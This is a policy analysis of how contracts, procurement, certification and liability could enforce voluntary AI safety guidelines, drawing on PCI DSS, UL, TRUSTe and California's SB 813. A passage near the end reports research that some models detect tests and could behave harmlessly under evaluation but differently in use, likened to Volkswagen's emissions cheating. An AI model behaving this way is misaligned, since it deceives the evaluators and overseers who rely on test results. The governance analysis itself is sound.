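The payment-card industry has used contracts to impose private security rules on millions of businesses. The big card networks agreed on a common standard, PCI DSS, in 2004. It includes rules on encrypting card numbers and controlling who can see them. In 2006 five networks, including Visa and Mastercard, created a council to maintain the standard but kept enforcement for themselves.

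The rules bind merchants through a chain of contracts. A card network requires the banks that handle card payments to make sure their merchants comply, and each bank writes the standard into its merchant contracts. The largest merchants need an outside or specially trained assessor every year, while small ones usually fill in a questionnaire. If a merchant breaks the rules, the network can fine the bank, which passes the fine on to the merchant. In the worst case, the merchant loses the ability to take cards.

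Publishing the payment card security standard was not enough to get most large merchants to follow it. In December 2006, Visa announced fines of up to $25,000 a month for the banks of large merchants that missed its deadlines, and set aside $20 million in rewards for compliance. According to Visa, the share of its largest American merchants that had shown compliance rose from about 12% in early 2006 to 77% by the end of 2007. The deadlines probably explain much of the rise, although publicity about stolen card data may have helped.

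Passing an assessment didn't guarantee security. The retailer Target passed one in September 2013, and within three months thieves had stolen about 40 million card numbers from its systems. Companies also found it hard to stay compliant. Verizon, whose assessors check companies against the standard, reported that about 55% of those it examined in 2016 were still fully compliant at their next assessment. By 2019 the figure was below 28%.

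An AI consortium could copy the split between a body that writes the rules and customers that enforce them, but copying the card networks' power would be much harder. Few shops can survive without taking cards, and the networks' member banks lose money to fraud when a merchant is careless, so they have a reason of their own to enforce the standard. AI has no equivalent gatekeeper. Frontier developers sell directly to customers as well as through cloud companies, and a cloud company loses little if a model it sells helps someone attack a third party.

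### Where buyers are weak

Only a few companies make the most capable models, so an agency that wants one can't easily refuse to buy from all of them. Suppliers also help to write the terms. GSA revised its clause after complaints from industry, and *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) names Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia among the critics. A June draft had already added written notice and a chance to fix problems before termination for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). That is a normal protection for suppliers. The final text also requires only "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factually, which makes a breach harder to prove. But the government can now suspend a model at any time, even without a performance problem.

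Very low prices weaken the threat to withhold payment. Hickok reports that xAI agreed to provide Grok for 18 months at $0.42 per agency, and that OpenAI had a similar deal for $1. GSA's clause also limits what a supplier owes for removing its model after a termination for cause to 25% of the order, which would be 25 cents on a $1 order. The developers presumably hope for larger contracts later, though, so they still have something to lose.

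Buyers can undermine their own requirements by accepting the seller's tests, as OMB's memorandum on bias allows. The memorandum also requires agencies to update existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", although they must do so before extending them. Most of the leading developers already had contracts when it came out.

Politicians can use the same purchasing power for purposes that have little to do with safety. On 20 October 2026, the Pentagon issued template language for tenders and contracts to enforce Trump's neutrality rule (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Officials could put a consortium's safety tests into the same templates, but a later administration could remove the tests. In a 2024 memorandum, the Biden administration told agencies to make suppliers test their AI, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, and hand over the results.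 The Trump administration replaced that memorandum within about six months.

A government can use its contracts to demand fewer safeguards. Early in 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop terms that barred the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused, the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, and the company went to court. A consortium would have trouble relying on the Pentagon to enforce its guidelines if the two disagreed about what was safe.

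Contracts also cover only what the buyer receives. The government might get a special version of a model, while the public uses another that nobody has tested to the same standard. A model that a developer uses only internally may never enter a contract, although METR's concern about rogue deployments was about that kind of use. An agency can also obtain models with downloadable weights free of charge, so it may not need a contract for them. OMB tells agencies to check such models before use but doesn't require them to apply the rest of its memorandum on bias. A buyer could partly address these limits by asking for evidence about the developer's whole safety programme, but a developer with many other customers might refuse.

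### Whether purchasing has changed behaviour

The clearest evidence that public purchasing can spread a voluntary standard comes from construction. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, Simcoe and Toffel (2014) studied Californian cities that required their own new buildings to meet LEED, a private environmental standard. Private developers in those cities, who were not bound by this rule, also began using LEED more than developers in similar cities, and more local professionals became accredited in it. City contracts apparently gave architects and builders a reason to learn the standard, which made it easier for private clients to use. Public contracts for AI evaluation could likewise help evaluators hire and train staff who could then serve private customers too.

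The Pentagon's experience with cybersecurity is less encouraging. Contractors had until the end of 2017 to implement NIST's controls, but in 2019 the department's inspector general found that they were not doing so consistently. The Pentagon had mostly trusted contractors to assess themselves. In November 2025 it began phasing in a scheme that requires outside assessments for many contracts.

There is much less evidence for frontier AI. The federal requirements are recent, and the documents OMB asks for are mostly ones that developers already published, so a developer can comply without changing anything. Hickok found that xAI had released Grok 4 without a system card and that the later Grok 4.1 card did not contain the word "bias", while the government kept using the product. No public case shows a frontier developer delaying a release or strengthening a safeguard because a purchasing rule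 required it. Companies may have made such changes privately to win contracts, but agencies publish too little about their negotiations for outsiders to know.

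## Certification: how a seal is earned and what it proves

A city that wants to buy only tested models can ask for a certificate if nobody on its staff can judge a test report. ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. A consortium could write the requirements, issue the certificates, or both. The buyer would rely on the certifier's judgement, so it would need to know what the certifier examined and whether the certifier ever refuses a certificate.

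### From standard to seal

The most developed certification scheme in AI covers companies' internal procedures. In 2023 ISO and its sister organisation, the IEC, published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems. A management system is the set of policies, risk assessments, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation controls how it builds or uses AI. A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, came out in July 2025 and tells certifiers how to audit these systems. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from an Indian accreditation board, reproduces many of the rules. A company earns and keeps a certificate in six steps:

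1. The company decides which of its activities the certificate should cover and signs a contract for an audit against the standard.
2. Auditors first read the company's documents and decide whether it is ready. They then interview staff, watch them work and sample records to find out whether the company follows its own policies.
3. People at the certifier who took no part in the audit decide whether to grant the certificate. The company must already have corrected any major failing, but a plan is enough for minor ones.
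4. The certifier allows the company to advertise its certificate. The company can't put the mark on a product or suggest that the certifier has approved one.
5. Auditors return at least once a year and repeat the full audit in the third year. The company must report major changes in the meantime.
6. If the company stops meeting the standard, the certifier can suspend or withdraw the certificate. After a withdrawal, the company must stop mentioning it in advertising.

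Having someone other than the auditors decide whether to certify a company guards against auditors who have become too friendly with a client, though they all still work for a firm that the client pays. Certifiers also can't sell AI consulting to the companies they certify. But the company agrees to the audit dates in advance, which gives it time to prepare. Outsiders also learn little from the result. The certifier must tell anyone who asks whether a certificate is valid, but it needs the client's consent to release the audit report.

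### A certified company and a certified model

In January 2025 Anthropic announced that the audit firm Schellman had certified its management system under ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate gave customers evidence that Anthropic had procedures for managing AI risks and followed them. It didn't cover whether a Claude model would help someone break into a network, because the standard sets no pass mark for that. Under the 2025 rules, the certificate must include a statement that it doesn't authorise product labelling. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, targets individual systems, as AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* points out.

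A management certificate can still be useful, because a company with good procedures is more likely to test its next model properly and to notice when something goes wrong, whereas a test result describes only the model that was tested. But a company could follow its procedures faithfully and still release a dangerous model if its own policy allowed it.

MLCommons, a non-profit consortium with more than 125 members and partners, tests models directly. In its AILuminate benchmark, a chat model responds to prompts that could draw out harmful answers. The official test uses 12,000 confidential prompts, according to MLCommons' *Technical Users*. Other AI models then judge the answers, and MLCommons grades the model mainly by comparing it with a reference system. The table uses an invented figure of 240 bad answers for the reference system.

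| Grade | Rule | Bad answers out of 12,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference system's | More than 720 |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference system's | 361 to 720 |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference system's | 120 to 360 |
| Very Good | Less than half the reference system's | 12 to 119 |
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of all answers | Fewer than 12 |

"Good" therefore means about as safe as the reference system, which is reassuring only if the reference system is safe. In the first results, from December 2024, no model was rated Excellent, and a research model from the Allen Institute for AI was rated Poor. The test can evidently produce bad grades, though the institute hadn't designed that model for public use.

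MLCommons lets companies use the AILuminate name to report official results accurately, but not to advertise scores from their own unofficial runs. In February 2026 MLCommons announced plans to turn the benchmark into a fuller assurance programme, with a simple risk label for non-specialists. It argued that ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't specify the measurements needed to show that a model's risks are acceptable. Developers could take practice tests before the official one, which might help them fix real weaknesses but might also teach them to do well on this kind of prompt. The programme's backers include Google and Microsoft, which make models that the label could grade.

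Neither a company certificate nor a model label covers a finished product. A bank might build an agent on a model with an excellent grade and then let it move money without anyone checking. In its *Response to the FSB Consultation Report* (2026), a letter to an international body of financial regulators, MLCommons accepts that a certifier has to assess the model together with its tools, controls and workflow. It adds that each result should include the system version and how long the result remains valid. A separate international standard, ISO/IEC 17065, covers certifiers of products and services, and ISO (2025) says schemes for AI products can incorporate the rules in ISO/IEC 42006. But somebody would still have to decide what each kind of product must do to pass.

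### Who checks the certifier

ISO doesn't certify anyone, and any firm can offer to certify companies against ISO standards. A careful buyer therefore looks for an accredited certifier. In the United States, the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) accredits certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001. The British certifier BSI (2026) announced in March 2026 that it was the first to hold accreditation for the standard from the American, British and Dutch accreditors.

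Teams from other accreditation bodies evaluate each accreditor against an international standard, and accreditors that pass recognise each other's work, ILAC explains. A single organisation, Global ACI, has managed this recognition since 1 January 2026, according to ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation*. The system is still new to AI. Canada's accreditor approved its first certifier of AI management systems using a draft of ISO/IEC 42006 because the final version wasn't ready, IAF (2025) reported.

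Accreditation is usually optional, and it has its own conflict of interest. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* places the AI programme in the accreditor's fee schedule, so certifiers pay the body that checks them, much as companies pay their certifiers. EU law reduces the temptation to shop for a lenient accreditor by allowing only one per member state and restricting competition between national accreditors.

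In Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, Shea Brown, who runs the AI audit firm BABL AI, says clients can't tell which firms are able to do the work, so they rely on reputation and personal contacts. Accreditation would help, because an accreditor can check an auditor's training, independence and record-keeping. It is harder for an accreditor to establish that the auditor's tests detect dangerous models, since that is partly an unsolved scientific question.

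A consortium might also have to choose between accrediting evaluators and running tests itself. International rules bar accreditors from offering the services they accredit, because they would then be judging their competitors. If the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI did both, a rejected auditor could reasonably complain that the authority was protecting its own business.

### Underwriters Laboratories

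A seal has force when someone with power over a company wants to see it and the company could fail to get it. The mark of Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which appears on many American electrical goods, met both conditions from the start. Fire insurers hired an engineer, William Merrill, to inspect the electrical installations at the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago. The next year he opened a small testing laboratory with insurers' money. The insurers paid for damage when faulty equipment started a fire, so they needed a laboratory that would reject such equipment.

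Manufacturers gradually took over the cost by paying for tests of their own products, and by about 1917 their fees could support the laboratory. Under this company-pays model, insurers and building inspectors still relied on the results and had good reason to notice if they were wrong. UL also had many clients, so it could fail a product even if the manufacturer left in protest. Its inspectors make unannounced visits to factories to check that products on the line still match the sample that passed.

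Government rules later increased the demand for certification. Local electrical codes often call for equipment that a recognised laboratory has approved, and federal workplace safety rules require such approval for many products. Since 1988 the federal government has run a programme to recognise competing laboratories, so a manufacturer can often choose its tester. The government checks the laboratories, and they test against published standards, so they have less room to be lenient than rating agencies had when grading mortgage securities. UL's testing business is now a listed company with revenue of nearly $2.9 billion in 2024, so fees can pay for testing on a very large scale.

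An AI consortium would have a harder time finding users like those insurers. Investigators can often trace a fire to a faulty lamp, and an insurer with thousands of policies soon learns which products cause fires. Major AI accidents are rarer, and an investigator may not be able to tell whether the model, the product built on it or the user was at fault.

### Hospital accreditation

American hospitals need government approval to receive money from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and some disabled people. Since Medicare began in 1965, hospitals have been able to meet most of the conditions for approval through accreditation by a private non-profit, now called the Joint Commission. They can ask for a state inspection instead, but most choose a private accreditor. Congress ended the Joint Commission's special legal status in 2008, and the commission now needs federal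 approval like its competitors.

Hospitals pay the Joint Commission for accreditation. Its surveyors normally arrive unannounced at least once every three years, and the hospital has to correct the problems they find. The federal government also sends state inspectors to re-examine a sample of accredited hospitals, rather like the back-checks in Gujarat.

The money at stake makes the Joint Commission's approval hard to ignore, but it may also make that approval hard to withdraw. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2017 that the Joint Commission rarely withdrew accreditation even after government inspectors found serious safety violations. About 350 accredited hospitals were violating Medicare's requirements in 2014. An accreditor may reasonably hesitate to threaten the income of a town's only hospital. A consortium would face a similar choice if thousands of businesses depended on a certified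 model. It would probably need milder penalties, such as barring the model from riskier uses while the developer fixed it.

Accredited hospitals also don't seem to be much better than others. In a 2018 study in the *BMJ*, Lam, Figueroa and colleagues compared results for more than 4 million Medicare patients at about 4,400 hospitals. Among patients with common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at privately accredited hospitals, compared with 10.6% at hospitals reviewed by state inspectors. That difference could be due to chance, although readmissions were slightly lower at the accredited hospitals. The study suggests that private accreditation offered little advantage over state inspection, but it can't show what would happen without any inspection, because both groups had to meet Medicare's conditions.

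### Seals on websites

In the late 1990s, online shops began paying for seals to assure customers that their privacy practices were trustworthy. The best-known certifier was TRUSTe. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) tested whether sites with the TRUSTe seal deserved more trust than sites without it.

Edelman assessed about half a million of the web's most popular sites using safety ratings from SiteAdvisor, a company he advised. SiteAdvisor's automated systems gave each site a unique email address to see how much junk mail followed. They also installed any software the site offered and checked it for spyware. By these measures, 50 of the 924 sites with TRUSTe's seal (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without it. The gap remained when Edelman compared only sites that offered downloads or email sign-ups, so it wasn't just because TRUSTe's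 clients ran more complicated sites.

The likely cause is adverse selection, in which the firms with something to hide are the most eager to apply. A well-known firm gains little from a seal, while a dubious one may gain a lot. Suppose 24 of 80 sound firms and 16 of 20 unsound ones apply, and the test passes every sound applicant and half of the unsound ones.

| | All firms | Applicants | Firms with the seal | Firms without it |
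|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 80 | 24 | 24 | 56 |
| Unsound | 20 | 16 | 8 | 12 |
| Share unsound | 20% | 40% | 25% | 18% |

The test reduces the unsound share from 40% of applicants to 25% of firms with the seal. But a customer who picks a certified firm is still more likely to get an unsound one than a customer who picks at random from all firms, 20% of which are unsound. Edelman shows that a seal is evidence of soundness only if sound firms are more likely to hold it than unsound ones. Here 30% of the sound firms hold it (24 of 80), compared with 40% of the unsound ones (8 of 20).

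The certifier could fix this with a stricter test. If only four unsound applicants passed, 14% of the certified firms would be unsound (4 of 28), compared with 20% of all firms. Making every firm apply would work even better. The original test would then pass 80 sound firms and 10 unsound ones, so 11% of the certified firms would be unsound. A mediocre test can therefore be useful when a law or a powerful buyer makes it compulsory, but do harm as a voluntary seal.

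TRUSTe rarely took its seal away. Edelman cites a report of only two revocations in ten years, and found that none of the 3,416 complaints TRUSTe received from January 2003 led it to require a member to change anything. TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful one had to make changes first. Its rules covered privacy, not junk mail or unwanted software, so Edelman was partly measuring something TRUSTe hadn't promised, though customers may not have known that.

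The FTC (2015) alleged that between 2006 and 2013 TRUSTe also skipped more than 1,000 of the annual recertifications it had promised. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (2014).

A competitor, BBBOnLine, examined applicants more closely. Only 3 of its 287 certified sites in Edelman's data were untrustworthy, though the numbers were too small to rule out chance. But it was slow, had a backlog of applications and attracted few sites. Few companies needed the seal, and BBBOnLine eventually closed its privacy programme to new applicants.

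Adverse selection is probably less of a danger among the handful of frontier developers, which journalists and rivals watch closely, than among the thousands of companies that build products on their models. Most customers know nothing about these companies, so a seal that is easy to get could be worth a lot to an untrustworthy one.

### What an AI test can prove

Even a strict and honest certifier can only certify what it knows how to measure. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but their training may have taught the models only to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra worries that people are talking about "verifying" and "auditing" safety claims before companies make claims precise enough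 to check.

Differences in set-up make retests hard to match, and they also affect ordinary benchmark scores. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* describes how developers ran the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified differently. OpenAI used a subset of 477 tasks and averaged over four attempts for one model, while Google seems to have used the full set and averaged over ten. A pass mark would mean little until the certifier specified these details.

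An accurate test can also fail to support the claim on the seal. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) suggests asking what someone is claiming, what they tested and whether the two match. Its example is GPQA, a respected set of science questions whose results people often use to support inflated claims about general reasoning. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends similar questions for safety evaluations. If a model refuses test prompts asking how to make a pathogen, that doesn't show it would refuse a determined expert over a week of conversation. AILuminate has this limit too because its method relies on single exchanges, as MLCommons acknowledges.

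A test can also miss rare failures by chance. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 12,000 test prompts. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of that result is (1 − *p*)^12,000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 in 12,000, or 0.025%. The test therefore can't confidently rule out a rate just below that. At that rate, a million similar prompts from the public would produce about 250 harmful answers. A certifier might accept that for rude or misleading replies, but not for working instructions for a weapon. This estimate also holds only if the public's prompts resemble the test's, and people trying to misuse a model will look for prompts that don't.

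Some models can also detect when they are being tested, and Apollo Research (2026) warns that a deceptive one could appear harmless during an evaluation and behave differently once in use. Volkswagen's emissions certificates were unreliable for a similar reason. Its diesel cars contained software that recognised an official test and turned the pollution controls fully on, while on the road some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model could learn to behave differently under test without its developer intending it. More prompts of the same kind wouldn't solve the problem, and Apollo argues that evaluators need deeper access, including to a model's internal workings.

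Models also change faster than most certificates expire. A management certificate runs for three years with yearly visits, so a developer that releases a model every three months could launch several between visits. MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* sets a stricter rule for that test by treating any change that affects how the tested system works as creating a different system. That is scientifically sensible, but a developer that updates its chatbot every week would almost never have a current grade. A consortium could allow small updates after a short repeat test and require a full one after a major change, though it would need a way to tell the two apart.

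Finally, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes limits on access, information and time that other outside evaluators face, and a certifier may face them too. ISO/IEC 42006 has a good rule that the client must say before the audit what it can't show the certifier. If the certifier decides that it can't judge the system without that material, the audit can't go ahead until the client grants access. An AI consortium could apply the same rule to model tests, so that a developer couldn't withhold evidence the certifier needs and still get a seal.

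Better technology might make developers more willing to agree to outside testing. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind pilot that uses cryptographically secure environments for testing with proprietary benchmarks. This appeals to both sides because the developer needn't see the secret questions and the evaluator needn't take away the model. It wouldn't help an auditor who needs to question staff or read internal reports. AVERI, an institute that promotes frontier AI auditing, has proposed four "AI Assurance Levels", according to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). It argues that credible audits depend on deep, secure access to non-public information. Such levels could keep people from mistaking a quick outside test for a thorough investigation.

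With these limits, an honest AI certificate would have to be narrow. It might read:

> Version 3.2 of this model, without web access, gave 9 harmful answers to 12,000 confidential prompts in October 2026. The evaluator did not test long conversations or examine the model's training. This certificate expires after six months, or earlier if the developer changes the model.

A buyer could use that statement, but it would look less impressive on an advertisement than "certified safe".

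### Living on certification fees

Certification could pay for a consortium if enough developers wanted the seal. If developers submitted 25 models a year, the consortium would have to charge $1.6 million per model to cover the $40 million budget from the earlier examples. A frontier developer could easily afford that. But a developer that submitted five of the 25 models would provide $8 million a year, a fifth of the budget, and could take its business elsewhere if the consortium refused to certify one. UL depends less on any single client because its fees come from far more of them.

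Income from certification might also arrive late. In its July 2026 letter, MLCommons said that assurance efforts were still small in scale and influence because of high start-up costs and doubts about whether regulators would recognise them. It also noted that the US Federal Reserve's revised guidance on banks' models, issued in April, excludes generative AI and agents. A bank therefore can't yet assume that its supervisor will count buying a certified model in its favour. A consortium would probably need money from founders, governments or donors until buyers or regulators began asking for the seal, as UL needed support from insurers in its early years.

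How a certifier charges affects the pressure to pass applicants. Edelman pointed out that a trust authority earned a fee for certifying a site and nothing for rejecting one. Charging for the test in advance, whatever the result, removes that immediate reward. But refusing a certificate would still lose the certifier the income from annual checks, while failing applicants could earn it retest fees. It could reduce both temptations by charging only what each check costs, or by letting a pooled fund pay.

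A consortium could also publish how many applicants it refuses and how many certificates it withdraws, without naming the companies, so buyers could see whether anyone fails.

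## Liability and insurance: making departure from guidelines costly

A guideline can also matter after an accident. If an AI system injures people or destroys property, the victims may sue, and a court must then decide whether the developer was careful enough. The prospect of losing such a case, or paying more for insurance against it, gives a developer a reason to follow a guideline that no law enforces.

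### How a guideline reaches a courtroom

Many of these claims would be for negligence. The claimant has to prove that the developer owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and so caused the harm. The standard of care is the caution a court expects of a reasonable party in the same position. The California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed a bill, since enacted, that stops defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. Disputes there are therefore more likely to be about how careful the developer was.

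An expert witness usually introduces the guideline in a case, explaining what it recommends and how many developers follow it. The claimant's lawyer then shows that the defendant skipped a recommended test. The defendant can reply that the guideline was out of date or that the test wouldn't have found the flaw. A defendant that belongs to the consortium that wrote the guideline would have trouble dismissing it, while an outsider could argue that competitors wrote it to suit themselves.

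Plaintiffs already challenge developers' safety testing in court. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI. They alleged, among other things, that the company had compressed months of planned safety testing into one week. An accepted guideline on how long such tests should take would have given both sides a standard for judging whether a week was enough.

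The leading American case on industry practice is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs were towing coal barges in 1928 when a gale sank the barges. Radio broadcasts had warned of the storm, but neither tug had a working receiver, and most tug owners didn't supply radios. A federal appeals court held the tugs' owner liable anyway. Judge Learned Hand wrote that common practice is often a fair measure of reasonable care but never settles the question, because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a useful device.

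A developer can still lose a liability suit after following a weak guideline, which limits how much a captured consortium can protect its members. Courts can also rule for a developer that had a sound reason to depart from a good guideline.

### The cost of a test and the loss it could prevent

Hand later put the question as a formula. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, he compared the burden of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of the accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*. Most precautions only reduce a risk, so the useful version compares the cost with the reduction. Omitting the precaution looks careless if:

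*B* < (reduction in *P*) × *L*

Suppose an evaluation costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a $500 million loss by one percentage point. It saves $5 million on average, so a developer that skips it looks careless. The evaluation is worth its cost if it cuts the chance by more than 0.4 percentage points.

Lawyers would dispute that one percentage point. A test prevents a loss only if it finds a flaw and the developer fixes it. Say there is a 10% chance that the model has a serious flaw, the test would find it 50% of the time, and an unrepaired flaw would cause the loss 20% of the time. Multiplying these gives a reduction of one percentage point. If the test would find the flaw only 10% of the time, the reduction is 0.2 percentage points, worth $1 million, and skipping the test was reasonable.

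Repairs cost money too. With these figures, the test has a 5% chance of finding a flaw. If fixing it causes a month's delay that costs $60 million, as in the earlier example, that adds $3 million to the expected cost. The total is then $5 million, the same as the benefit, and the case becomes close. Developers will probably stress the cost of delay for this reason.

Juries rarely do this arithmetic, and judges usually ask them what a reasonable party would have done. A guideline helps the claimant on both risk and cost, since it is evidence that people in the industry knew about the danger and thought the test affordable.

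Liability can also discourage testing. If a developer finds a flaw and releases the model anyway, the claimant's lawyers can obtain a test report that wouldn't exist if the developer had never looked. Failing to test can itself be negligent, but the claimant then has to prove what the test would have found. When a guideline names a specific test, a developer that skipped it has less excuse for not knowing about the flaw.

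### Evidence, presumption or safe harbour

A legislature can decide how much protection a company gets for following a guideline or passing an audit. It has three main choices.

If a statute treats compliance with the guidelines only as evidence of due care, the court weighs it with the other evidence, as it probably would without the statute. A rebuttable presumption makes the court assume that the developer took due care until the claimant offers enough evidence to the contrary. A safe harbour protects the developer from liability if it met the stated conditions, however careless it was in other ways.

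The table shows how these might affect a developer that has passed an evaluation but still has a 1% chance of causing a $500 million loss. The chances of losing in court are invented. The last column is what the developer would save in liability by taking a further precaution that halves the remaining risk.

| Legal effect of passing | Chance of losing a lawsuit | Expected liability | Saved by a further precaution |
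|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | $3 million | $1.5 million |
| Evidence | 50% | $2.5 million | $1.25 million |
| Rebuttable presumption | 40% | $2 million | $1 million |
| Safe harbour | 5% | $250,000 | $125,000 |

A safe harbour gives the developer the strongest reason to get evaluated, because it removes $2.75 million of expected liability, compared with $500,000 if the result is only evidence. But it also gives the developer the least reason to do more than the guideline requires. If the further precaution costs $900,000 and saves the public $2.5 million on average, the developer would pay for it in every case except the safe harbour.

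States have tried safe harbours in cybersecurity. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a business has a defence to some lawsuits over data breaches if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. Firms know much more about securing a database than about proving that a frontier model is safe, so the Ohio approach may not transfer well to AI.

### Connecticut's evidentiary provision

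Connecticut adopted a narrowed version of the weakest of the three effects. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) creates a pilot programme, starting in October 2027, in which the state will approve up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs). Each will check whether AI models meet standards for preventing harm, and participation is voluntary for developers.

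A developer can use its verification as evidence only in a private lawsuit over personal injury or property damage, and only if the state approved the IVO to check for the kind of harm at issue. If an IVO verified a model's defences against hacking, the developer couldn't cite the result in a case about bad medical advice. The evidence is inadmissible in an enforcement action by the attorney general or a state agency, and it creates no presumption or defence in such an action.

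The act removes these provisions for a developer that acted recklessly, misled the verifier about something important or failed to make a correction the verifier required. Read literally, this oddly lifts the ban on using the evidence against the state as well as the permission to use it in private lawsuits. In its summary for legislators, the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) more sensibly interprets the act as barring such a developer from using the evidence at all. A court may have to decide which reading is correct.

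Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification, is probably too generous in calling the evidence rule "a meaningful market incentive" to take part. A court could normally hear about a relevant audit without any special law, so the word "solely" in the act may exclude more audit evidence than the act newly allows. For example, the pilot covers standards for data privacy, but a verified developer couldn't use the result in a lawsuit over a privacy breach that injured nobody and damaged no property.

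Connecticut's main business lobby, CBIA, objected that the pilot in an earlier bill with the same limit offered no "true legal safe harbor" (*Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries*, 2026). Its vice-president, Chris Davis, argued that verification has to "offer real value to the companies that participate". Companies may stay away if verification is expensive and does little for them in court. But keeping the evidence out of state enforcement usefully prevents a private verifier's mistake from constraining the attorney general.

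The state has to evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, only 15 months after it starts. By then it will know how many developers signed up, but probably not how juries treat a verified model, since a serious injury case can easily take longer than that to reach trial.

### The protection California dropped

California first proposed a safe harbour, then dropped it in stages. Under the March 2025 version of SB 813, the attorney general would have designated private organisations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified system hurt someone, its certificate would have been a defence to any claim except one for intentional misconduct. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) records that Fathom sponsored the bill and named itself as one of the few organisations likely to qualify as a certifier.

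Supporters of California's Senate Bill 813, including a group of academics, argued that AI changes too fast for ordinary agencies to regulate. They said independent experts could update their standards quickly, and legal clarity would encourage companies to meet them. They have a point, because without a legal benefit, a careful company pays for certification and then faces the same lawsuits as its careless competitors. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* urged lawmakers not to decide too early what the rules should be or who certifies that a company is making a good-faith effort.

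The committee's staff imagined a company that buys a certified AI system for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not have recovered anything from the company or the developer. The defence would also have given companies a reason not to look for dangers, since a company that didn't know about a danger could hardly have intended the harm. The staff also expected certifiers to compete for clients by lowering their standards.

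The Consumer Attorneys of California, a group of plaintiffs' lawyers, argued that a safe harbour was unnecessary because a company could already tell a court that it had met a good standard. They saw no reason for victims to bear the loss if the standard was poor. These lawyers have an interest in keeping such lawsuits possible, but their argument follows directly from *The T.J. Hooper*.

The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, then agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption of due care, for developers only. A claimant could rebut the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. The presumption may have protected developers less than it seemed to, because a claimant in a negligence case already has to produce evidence of carelessness. It might still have helped developers negotiate cheaper settlements or get weak cases dismissed early.

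The presumption was gone by January 2026. California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) doesn't list it among the bill's provisions, although the attached cost estimate still mentions it. The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) suggest it disappeared in the same rewrite that took the job of designating certifiers away from the attorney general. TechNet, a technology trade group that had opposed the original bill, complained that the new version lacked "clear incentives".

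The governor signed the final version of California's SB 813 in September 2026. The text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit under a standard identified by the state "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over AI harm. The June version, described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), lacked that sentence but already provided that a company isn't liable solely because it missed a standard. Because of the word "solely", a claimant can still use that failure alongside other evidence.

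California's law has thus ended up close to the rule Hand set in 1932. This is reasonable while AI tests prove so little, because a court can give a careful audit a lot of weight and a superficial one very little, which a safe harbour would prevent. The law also gives a consortium a chance to influence the state's criteria, since the state must consider existing standards and guidelines when it sets them. A developer could more easily rely in court on a guideline that the state had identified.

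### False claims to follow a guideline

A company that ignores a guideline may break no law, but one that falsely claims to follow it may violate Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans deceptive business practices. The FTC has to show that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers and that it mattered to their decisions. It doesn't have to prove that anyone was injured or that the company meant to deceive.

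Legal action against false claims has given force to voluntary schemes before. American companies could choose whether to join the Privacy Shield, an arrangement for transferring personal data from Europe, by promising to follow a set of privacy principles. The FTC brought a series of cases against companies that claimed to take part but had never finished joining or had let their certification lapse.

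Specific claims are the easiest to challenge. In 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised that its tool could detect AI-written text with 98% accuracy. The FTC said independent testing had found 53% accuracy on general text. In 2024 Texas's attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals AI summaries of patients' records and had advertised a rate of severe errors below 1 in 100,000. Pieces denied wrongdoing and agreed to disclose more about how it measured accuracy.

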